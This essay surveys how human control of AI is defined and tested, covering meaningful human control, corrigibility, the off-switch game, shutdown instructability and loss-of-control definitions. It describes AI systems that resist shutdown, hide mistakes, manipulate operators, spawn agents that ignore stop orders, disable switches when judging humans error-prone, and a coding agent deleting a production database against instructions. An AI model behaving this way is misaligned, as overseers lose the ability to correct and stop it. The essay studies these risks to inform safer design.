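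The third property is that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A hospital that blames a pharmacist for bad orders makes the pharmacist a scapegoat if the pharmacist is not allowed to cancel them, or is allowed to but has only two seconds to read each one. The pharmacist has too little authority in the first case and too little ability in the second.

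The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition. It requires a forward link, so that people know when they are making a morally important decision, and a backward link, so that others can later find that decision. This means recording choices that might otherwise exist only in someone's memory.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four might still not be. They also treat each property as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of each is enough.

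### Attempts at measurement

Researchers have made more progress in measuring tracing than tracking. In earlier work, Calvert and his colleagues scored automated driving by estimating how much meaningful control each person connected with a car could exert over it. His 2025 framework extends the analysis to any autonomous system and maps the people who influence that system, from users and remote supervisors to designers, regulators and the wider public. Calvert finds tracking harder to capture because the reasons come from all of these people, and someone has to define and validate those reasons for each system.

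*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests tracking directly in AI models that process both images and text. In the test scene, an automated car has spent 24 seconds behind a slow cyclist. The other lane is empty, but a double solid line forbids overtaking. In an earlier study, most experts on automated vehicles recommended overtaking anyway. The researchers asked three versions of GPT-4.1 what the car should do and ran each set-up 30 times.

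When the prompt gave no reasons, the models never overtook. The researchers then added 13 kinds of consideration, including safety, legality, efficiency and fairness, with avoiding physical harm always first. With these reasons, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook without that instruction, and did so in only 8 runs with it.

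A system that changes its behaviour after someone adds reasons to its prompt could just be following instructions. Suryana and colleagues' next test is more informative because it kept the reasons fixed and varied the circumstances, this time with a vehicle approaching in the other lane. According to a statistical model fitted to the results, increasing the time before a collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raised the probability of overtaking from 12 to 74 per cent, as a careful driver would want. But mentioning that the passenger was in a hurry lowered that probability from 12 to 6 per cent, and limiting the explanation to a few sentences lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

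Like the classifier that relied on snow, the model was responding partly to the wrong thing, since the length of an explanation is not a moral reason to stay behind a cyclist. Testing its driving record alone might never have revealed this. Newer models were already available when Suryana and colleagues wrote, so their figures are weak evidence about the best current systems, but their method works on any model that can take the same inputs.

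In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulated car that would, without warning, steer toward a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. After each drive, participants rated how much control they had felt, whether the car had understood their intentions, and how responsible they had felt. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements of the driving, covering three of the four properties.

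The study confirmed one of the 15 predictions. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of the prediction. With only 24 participants, all from one university's student and research community, the study could easily have missed real links. Even so, it found a worrying problem with using questionnaires to measure control. Some drivers felt that the car understood them when its path happened to suit them, although it was following a recorded path with fixed settings and did not understand them at all.

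### Whose reasons count?

The cyclist scene also exposes a difficulty in the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that an automated car should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules, whereas Suryana and colleagues counted a model as aligned with expert judgement when it selected an action that broke one. A car that waits behind the cyclist responds to the legislature's reasons, while one that overtakes responds to the experts' reasons, and perhaps to those of a cyclist who dislikes having a car close behind. It is therefore unclear which car is tracking human reasons.

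The definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, without specifying whose they must be. A system can therefore disregard its operator and still qualify if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of designers, legislators or others. At the hospital, an agent would track the finance director's reasons by keeping stocks low and the ward manager's by keeping them high. If enough people's reasons count, almost any system will track someone's.

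Defenders reply that "relevant" is meant as a moral term. Designers must identify whose reasons matter, which reasons those are and how responsive the system has to be before they can judge whether it is under control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say designers should do this openly, with the people the system affects. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) defends tracking as a basis for guidelines in ordinary driving, where such conflicts are common.

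This reply is reasonable, but it means that two people could agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it was under control, because they disagreed about ethics.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples suggest that it is hard to say which reasons are relevant. They agree with critics that current weapons fail the tracking condition because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. But they also imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with those laws and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that this weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The two verdicts are consistent if the intentions of whoever deploys the weapon determine which reasons are relevant, but then the reasons of legislators and civilians count only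 if the commander cares about them.

It makes some sense to count the unlawful attack as under meaningful human control, because such control is supposed to ensure that someone can answer for what happens, and the commander plainly can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a system can be under such control and still pursue bad goals.

### One concept or several?

The philosopher Scott Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu summarise, examines each word of "meaningful human control" and finds many possible meanings. In the hospital example, "meaningful" might describe the control, so that a pharmacist with two seconds per order wouldn't have it, or the human, so that a pharmacist could have it but a porter couldn't. "Human" might mean the software's designer, its operator, the patient or the government. "Control" might cover the agent's training data, the information it receives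 or the orders it places. "Human control" could even mean control in a human style, which a machine might exercise by itself if it responded to the right reasons. Tracking without tracing would come close to that last meaning.

Liu and Xu report that the United States has also criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, and that it still has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian law. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, is sympathetic to the concept but begins by trying to remove an ambiguity in it. Mary Cummings prefers "meaningful human certification", in which qualified people test and approve autonomous systems, because machines already do some tasks better than the humans who are supposed to control them.

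Calvert defends meaningful human control against Cummings by arguing that it includes certification, because the certifier is one more person in the chain to whom we can trace a system's behaviour. Defenders could similarly reply to Robbins that the designer, the operator and the government occupy different places in one chain, and that a full analysis should cover all of them.

The reply works for most of the meanings on the list, but it broadens the concept and so makes it easier to satisfy. If certification, training, regulation and public pressure can all contribute to meaningful human control, a company can usually point to some of each. The phrase is therefore more useful as a set of questions for an inspector than as a verdict. Calling the hospital's agent "under meaningful human control" tells us little until someone specifies which people and reasons are meant and what standard applies.

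### Is this just alignment?

A system that meets the tracking condition does what certain people's reasons favour, which sounds much like alignment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list value alignment as one method for giving an AI system an accurate picture of the people it works with.

Tracking rules out alignment by coincidence. Suppose the purchasing agent always buys from the cheapest supplier, and the hospital currently wants that, so the two are aligned. If the hospital then learns that this supplier uses forced labour, an agent that tracks the hospital's reasons would change supplier, while an agent built only to minimise cost would not. But a careful definition of alignment could require the same flexibility, so this difference is not large.

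Tracing makes a clearer difference. If the hospital downloads an excellent purchasing agent from an anonymous developer, and nobody who could answer for the agent understands how it works, the agent might be perfectly aligned but would not be under meaningful *human* control.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires only that someone understand the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be able to change the system. An engineer could understand the purchasing agent thoroughly, accept the blame for its mistakes, and have no way to alter it after its release. Both conditions would still hold as long as the agent kept tracking the hospital's reasons.

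Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than this, since they say elsewhere in the paper that tracing calls for people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. Calvert's version of the condition includes the ability to act, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make ability and authority a separate property. These additions account for much of the difference between control and alignment, because a system that tracks people's reasons today may stop doing so. If the purchasing agent stopped, the engineer could explain exactly what had gone wrong and apologise, but the agent would keep placing orders.

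## Control as the ability to correct and shut down

An engineer who can only explain what an AI system did and apologise for it needs a way to shut it down. On the narrowest account of control, people control an AI system if and only if they can stop it.

One advantage of this account is that nobody has to settle the hospital's goals, or decide whose reasons its purchasing agent should track, before testing whether the agent stops when the pharmacist tells it to. The finance director and the ward manager disagree about stock levels but could agree on the result of that test. Stopping is also a catch-all response of the sort people need under Ashby's law, provided that someone notices the failure in time. People can usually repair a system once they have stopped it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed in *Corrigibility* that people correct contemporary AI systems by halting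 the program when they find a bug and changing it however they like.

People may not always be able to shut an AI system down. In 1951 Turing imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but a capable machine might act to prevent that, even without fearing death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee once it is off, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. In experiments, some AI models have resisted shutdown. A test of control therefore has to check both whether a system has an off switch and whether it tries to stop people from using it.

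### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set four criteria:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
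4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible too.

Each of the last three criteria covers a way an agent can make a switch useless without resisting anyone who presses it. The hospital's agent could halt whenever the pharmacist told it to but hide a bad forecast, so that the pharmacist never thought to stop it. It could notice that the cancel button had stopped working and keep ordering. Or it could set up a second agent that placed orders and took no instructions from the pharmacist.

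Soares and colleagues think that penalising a system for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown switch would leave the underlying problem in place. If the system still achieves its goals better when its programmers believe something false, a penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather have a system with no incentive to resist than one that would resist if it could.

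### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to remove a machine's incentive to resist being switched off by making it unsure of its objective. Their robot acts for a person's benefit but does not know exactly what would benefit that person. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that its plan was bad.

"The Off-Switch Game" models the interaction between a person and a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

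Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of:

0.6(1) + 0.4(−1) = 0.2

A person who never makes a mistake would allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth:

0.6(1) + 0.4(0) = 0.6

The robot's own objective therefore favours leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

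Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p. They will allow a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, which makes deferring worth:

0.6(1 − p) − 0.4p = 0.6 − p

This exceeds 0.2 only while p is below 0.4. Beyond that point, the robot expects to do more good by disabling the switch.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts at once. With equal stakes on both sides, as here, the robot defers as long as it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its action would defer only to someone who erred less than once in a hundred decisions, and one that was completely sure would defer only to someone who never erred.

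Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The toddler does not control that car, and nobody would want otherwise. But if the car wrongly judged an adult to be as unreliable as a toddler, the adult would not control it either.

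Any control that relies on a machine's estimate of people is vulnerable to errors in that estimate. The p in the calculation is the robot's estimate. If the pharmacist makes the wrong call on one order in ten but the purchasing agent puts the figure at five in ten, the agent will calculate that it does better by ignoring the pharmacist. Complaining may not help, because the agent will discount the complaint too. The arrangement is also least dependable when people need it most, because an agent that is both mistaken and very confident has the least reason to defer.

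Soares and colleagues had raised a related doubt about relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no doubt about the instruction to maximise satisfaction.

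Later work has mostly refined the original result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) again found that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate those preferences from the signal. A robot facing a fully rational person never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. This holds for several models of human error, including some in which a single number cannot express those preferences. The practical advice is to avoid building AI systems on models that leave out uncertainty.

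That is sensible advice, but uncertainty is necessary for deference, not sufficient. The robot in the example above is very uncertain, giving its action a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, yet it stops deferring once its estimate of p passes 0.4.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take a different approach. They define control by how a system behaves toward a person and what follows, without assuming anything about the system's motives. Their model of a "shutdown problem" is a causal diagram in which each arrow means that one thing can influence the next:

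D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is what the AI does before the person decides whether to stop it.
- H is the person's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down".
- D₂ is how the AI responds to the request.
- S records whether the AI has in fact shut down, along with any agents it has created. S = 0 means that it has.
- U is how good the outcome is for the person, with 0 as a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt separate the response D₂ from the event S because the response does not always determine the event. An AI may comply with a request while agents it created earlier keep working. A person can also bring about S = 0 by pulling the plug, however the AI would have responded.

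A "policy" is the AI's complete rule for making both decisions. U₀ is the value the person would get if the system shut down. A policy is "shutdown instructable", Carey and Everitt's version of corrigible, if it meets three conditions.

**Obedience** means that the system shuts down whenever the person asks:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that we imagine someone stepping in to make the request, whether or not it would normally have been made. Without the "do", a system could pass by making sure that nobody ever asked, because it would have no request to disobey. We would then learn nothing about how it would respond to one. Carey and Everitt call the version without "do" weak, or "on distribution", obedience.

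**Vigilance** concerns the person. Given what the person can observe, they must ask for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse in expectation:

if E[U | observations] < E[U₀ | observations], then H = 0

The policy must ensure this with probability 1. Obedience alone is not enough, because a system that stops on request can still lull or mislead the person into never asking. Wiener's bottle factory was obedient in this sense, but its owner was not vigilant. The condition allows people to ask too often, so someone who always demands shutdown is perfectly vigilant but will get little use out of the system.

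**Caution** means that shutting the system down would leave the person no worse off than the neutral level:

E[U₀] ≥ 0

It also rules out a case in which an obedient system with a vigilant overseer could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a hospital has let its purchasing staff go, the pharmacist overseeing an AI purchasing agent may correctly decide not to stop it even though it is doing a poor job, because no one is left to take over.

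Together, the three conditions guarantee that the policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] is at least 0. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the person gets the value of stopping. In every other situation, what the system does is at least as good as stopping. The policy as a whole is therefore worth at least as much as shutting down, and the caution condition ensures that shutting down is worth at least 0.

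Carey and Everitt's conditions match most of the criteria in *Corrigibility*. Obedience requires the system to assist with its own shutdown and to preserve the means by which a request leads to shutdown. It also requires any agents the system has created to stop, because shutdown (S = 0) includes them.

The match is less close for manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable system could manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, so long as it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. They maintain that such a system could not avoid being shut down by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information.

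The formulas seem weaker than that when information is withheld. Suppose the hospital's agent does +1 of good in nine weeks out of ten and −1 in the tenth. The agent knows which kind of week is coming but doesn't tell the pharmacist, who can't tell the weeks apart. Given what the pharmacist can observe, letting the agent run is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a week on average, so a pharmacist who never intervenes counts as vigilant. With the agent's information, the pharmacist would have stopped it in the bad weeks and obtained an average of 0.9. The condition requires only that people make good use of the information they have, so it can be met even when the agent withholds information they need.

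The definition still has practical advantages. The criteria in *Corrigibility* depend partly on a system's intentions, since a corrigible system must not *attempt* to deceive. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern behaviour and its results, which people can test without looking inside the system. They also apply to a particular system paired with a particular person. The same purchasing agent could be shutdown instructable with an experienced pharmacist but not with a new one who does not recognise a bad order.

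### The chatbot that was right for the wrong reason

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly capable future chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It may be able to influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it may also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window and carrying on.

Carey and Everitt compare two chatbot policies in a hypothetical case. Continuing the conversation is worth +1 to the half of users who enjoy it and −1 to the half who dislike it. Ending it is worth 0 to everyone. Under "respect and obey", the chatbot does not influence the user's decision and does as the user asks. Under "manipulate and invert", it manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask.

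| Policy | User | User asks it to | Chatbot | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | enjoys the chat | continue | continues | +1 |
| Respect and obey | dislikes the chat | stop | stops | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | enjoys the chat | stop | continues | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | dislikes the chat | continue | stops | 0 |

Both policies are worth 1/2 on average, and both end the chat for exactly the users who would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it always shuts down when continuing would be worse for the person, whatever the person asked for. Both chatbots are shutdown aligned, but only the one that respects and obeys is shutdown instructable.

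An advantage of shutdown alignment is that nobody has to watch the system all the time. A policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is also guaranteed to be beneficial. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and in some circumstances the reverse nearly holds. If a cautious system remains unsure what a person wants and doesn't shut down every time, it may be able to stop at the right moments only by letting the person give an accurate instruction and then obeying it. But the manipulative chatbot doesn't need accurate instructions, because it can work out what users want from what it has made them say.

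Few people would accept that the system's users are in control, even though they get the same results as everyone else. But it is hard to say what these users lack.

### If the person changed their mind

One way to test for control is to ask what would happen if the person came to want something different. Alexander Turner proposed this test in 2020 under the name "non-obstruction", and suggested that it explains why we want systems to be corrigible. Roughly, a system does not obstruct us if, for each of a range of goals we might have, keeping it on would leave us at least as well off as shutting it down.

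In Carey and Everitt's version, each possible change of mind pairs a new set of values with a new way of behaving. For example, someone who comes to dislike the chatbot may start asking it to stop. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after each one.

Suppose the chatbot's users no longer care about the conversation and only want the chatbot to obey them. Obedience is now worth +1 to them and disobedience −1. The manipulative chatbot disobeys everyone, so its policy is worth −1. If it shut down every time, it would satisfy the half who had asked it to stop and disappoint the others, for an average of 0. It therefore obstructs these users, who would be better off if it always shut down. The obedient chatbot would give them +1.

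The difference existed before anyone changed their mind, but it did not show in the results, just as jammed steering does not show while a car is on a straight road.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The restriction excludes people who stop paying attention when their values change, because a system can hardly be expected to serve someone who no longer notices what it does.

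Half of the proof follows from the argument that shutdown-instructable policies are beneficial, which works for the person's new values as well as the old ones. For the other half, Carey and Everitt take a policy with a flaw and construct a person whom the flaw would harm. If the system would ignore a request to stop in some rare circumstance, we can imagine a person who makes the request in that circumstance and for whom being ignored is a catastrophe. However rare the circumstance, a bad enough catastrophe makes the policy's expected value lower than that of shutting down. They construct a similar person for any lapse in vigilance.

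Carey and Everitt use this to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability 1. With any exception, there is some possible person whom the system would fail. But a standard that allows no exceptions is very hard to meet. Pharmacists take holidays and get tired, and no hospital can guarantee that one of them will ask for a shutdown every time it is needed. Carey and Everitt leave the question of how close to perfect vigilance is close enough for future work.

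The theorem leaves out caution, which matters for the hospital. Non-obstruction compares a system only with its own shutdown. If the hospital would be helpless without its purchasing agent, almost anything the agent does is better than switching it off, so the agent counts as non-obstructive. A person can therefore have a system that would serve them however they changed their mind, yet depend on it too much to stop it.

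### Designs that fall short

Three proposed designs aim at something like these conditions, and each leaves a gap.

Utility indifference addresses the problem of how much a system should value being shut down. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and shutting down on request at 2, with an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 0.5(10) + 0.5(2) = 6. If it can hide its mistakes so that nobody presses the button, and doing so subtracts 1 from its utility, it gets 9. If it valued shutting down at 20 instead, it would expect 15 by working normally but 20 by provoking someone into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes the incentives to hide mistakes and to provoke a shutdown.

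Under utility indifference, the agent therefore receives compensation that keeps the two outcomes equally valuable to it as its prospects change. Soares and colleagues found that this method produces an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up anything to influence whether they press it. But the agent won't give up anything to keep the button useful either. If it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

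The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 on average. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensation for a press equals what the agent expects when nobody has pressed the button. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent gets 10 either way. A more powerful agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press the button.

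Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, partly fixes this. The agent prepares both for being told to shut down and for not being told to, and it ignores any influence its actions might have over which happens. It therefore has a reason to make sure its machinery can be stopped and to avoid creating agents that would not obey, but no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an AI can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey the resulting instruction. The operator ends up with an expected value of −1/4, worse than if the AI had shut down.

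In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI must serve a person's values while learning them from the person's behaviour. The robot in the off-switch game is a simple example. Carey and Everitt show that this approach can produce a shutdown-aligned system if the AI knows the person's values from what it observes and some other conditions hold. But the AI may ignore people it considers irrational, and it can fail badly if it starts with false beliefs about how they behave.

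In one example, an operator wants one of three options, and the AI can manipulate the operator before hearing which. The AI believes its manipulation will shift the operator's answer by one place, so it manipulates the operator and then corrects for the shift. If the belief is right, the operator does well. If the manipulation had no effect, the correction makes an accurate answer wrong, and the operator gets −2/3. The operator would have gotten 2/3 in either case if the AI had asked without manipulating and then obeyed.

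Carey and Everitt propose a fourth method: choosing the most useful policy among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any such policy exists, this method finds one. Its usefulness is limited, because checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the person, and a system with complete information about this would need instructions much less.

### What counts as shutting down

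All of these results treat shutdown as a single event that either happens or doesn't. This is reasonable for a program on one computer that has barely interacted with the outside world. Soares and colleagues suggest that such a program could save its state to disk and turn off the power.

They then ask about an agent that receives a shutdown signal after it has begun to construct a building. If it immediately drops control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has started, parts of it will have to keep running for hours or days. If it is told to leave the site safe, it may interpret the instruction in a way nobody intended, and by then the people who gave the instruction have already decided that they don't trust the agent's judgement.

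Carey and Everitt add that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, because the network needs something to run it. They also say that switching off a system that has handed its work to other agents may be ineffective, since those agents will carry on. They suggest that a system that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user.

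These two aims can conflict. To return control of a power grid responsibly, a system might have to keep balancing supply and demand while human operators take over one region at a time. Until they finish, it still influences the world, and the operators rely on the system they wanted to stop. They could shorten the handover by keeping their own control room staffed and practised, so that an abrupt stop would do little harm. This is another example of caution, and it depends at least as much on the electricity company as on the AI.

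The hospital's agent is a small example of the problem of delegated work. Suppose that by the time the pharmacist stops it, the agent has placed standing orders with two suppliers and asked a logistics company's agent to rearrange next month's deliveries. If "shut down" means that the agent's program stops running, the pharmacist has succeeded. If it means that the agent's decisions stop affecting the hospital, somebody still has to find and cancel those orders, and may need the agent's records to do it. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, S = 0 requires any agents that the system created to have stopped, but it is less clear whether this covers an independent company's agent that was only acting on the system's request.

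Anyone who reports that people can stop a system should also specify what stops, how long stopping takes, what happens to unfinished work and who takes over. This makes the narrow test somewhat less simple, because judging whether a shutdown is acceptable requires deciding which outcomes matter.

### The test in a company's rules

Companies have begun to write the ability to correct and stop AI into their rules for models. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. The code would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). It would also bar them from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models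 as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

Several of these rules correspond to the formal conditions. The ban on resisting shutdown requires obedience. Clear communication and visible reasoning would help people to be vigilant by showing them more of what a model was about to do. The rule that any violation counts as a failure resembles the approach in *Corrigibility*, since it is meant to remove the incentive to misbehave. If a model could finish its task only by blocking a correction, finishing would no longer count as success.

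Caution requires more than a model that accepts every shutdown command, because the model might still become so embedded in a hospital's work that nobody dares to give one. A rule about the model's conduct can't prevent this by itself, because the hospital decides whether to keep staff who can do the purchasing without the model.

The code is also a statement of what Microsoft wants. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that after a six-week consultation the company would use it to train its models. Training may make resistance much rarer, which would help a great deal in practice, but it does not establish that a model would obey in untested circumstances, which are the ones Carey and Everitt's theorem concerns.

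A promise never to resist shutdown must also specify who may order it. If anyone who can reach the controls may do so, the toddler in the autonomous car could shut it down, and an intruder in the hospital pharmacy could shut down the agent there. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control because some users make unreasonable or harmful requests. At the hospital, someone would have to decide whether the pharmacist can stop the agent alone, whether management can restart it, and whether the software company can overrule them both.

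## Control defined by what can no longer be undone

Many policy writers define control by its loss. They describe a state in which people have clearly lost control, then ask how close a system has come to it. This lets them avoid specifying what stops, how fast, and on whose order, as a rule for shutting down the hospital's purchasing agent must. The approach relies on the hope that people who disagree about what control is can still agree on when it has been lost, much as people who disagree about what makes a company healthy can usually agree on when one is bankrupt.

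This suits a government, which has little reason to judge every agent in every hospital. It mainly needs to know which failures it could not repair, because it has to prevent those.

### The official wordings

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks for them to consider, including loss of control, which arises when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

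The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence by experts from many countries, defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside of anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the first half of this definition but requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

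The first half of the definition is circular because it explains losing control as a system being outside control. The useful part is the condition about recovery. The Code of Practice avoids the circularity by naming three abilities that someone could test separately. At the hospital, the pharmacist could tell the agent to use another supplier, the software company could change how the agent ranks suppliers, and the management could switch it off.

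But the Code's definition does not address whether control can be recovered. A model that ignored an instruction on Monday and obeyed it on Tuesday might count as a loss of control, depending on what "reliably" means. Elsewhere, the Code lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk, but does not require it.

The definition also doesn't specify which humans must lose these abilities. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can no longer shut down the copies and in that sense has lost control of the model. But each copy may still do what its new owner tells it to, and if so, it doesn't meet the Safety Report's requirement that a system operate outside anyone's control.

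The change in the Safety Report's wording also affects which cases count as loss of control. Suppose an AI system that runs a region's power grid stops accepting commands, and its operators could regain control only by blacking out the region for a month. This might not have counted as loss of control in 2025, because the operators have a clear path to regaining it, but it counts now because that path is extremely costly. The newer wording leaves open how costly is extreme, and for whom. For example, a month without surgery might ruin one hospital but make little difference to a national health service.

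Official definitions also differ over whether people can lose control when no system resists them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its discussion to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. It treats "passive" loss, in which people rely on AI too heavily, partly under a separate heading, human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has almost the same definition and keeps the older phrase about having no clear path, but it also counts passive loss.

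*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. By that definition, a hospital whose staff forget how to buy medicines has not lost control as long as its AI agent stays within its limits. A US Senate bill from September 2025 uses a much broader definition. In the paper's summary, an AI system meets it by behaving contrary to human instruction or operating beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes many ordinary bugs.

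### Putting a price on the loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use and did not find one. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they report that existing definitions differ on how intelligent a system must be, whether people lose control or oversight, and whether they could get it back. Definitions from other industries did not help either. In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

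They then compared the definitions in the Code of Practice and the 2025 Safety Report, because many experts had helped shape both, and found that the two could lead to different verdicts on past incidents. In one incident, an AI coding system deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The Code's definition could apply, since nobody had been able to direct the system reliably, but the Safety Report's did not, because regaining control was simple.

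Stix and colleagues therefore proposed grading events by severity and persistence instead of drawing a single boundary. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt what it has already set in motion. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage. If an AI system disrupts the supply of insulin, persistence depends on how hard it is to restore deliveries, while the patients who have died by then count toward severity.

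The grades are:

- **Deviation**, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control**, which causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**, which is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is set at about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues based it on thresholds that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for how much damage makes an event a national one. The thresholds were $100 million for a flood or a hurricane and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no accepted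 figure for that, so its position on their chart is only illustrative.

To see where the scenarios that worry researchers would fall, they reviewed 130 works. These yielded 40 scenarios that explained in detail how events would unfold and fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate their cost. For half of those, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. They converted each cost into a score:

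score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

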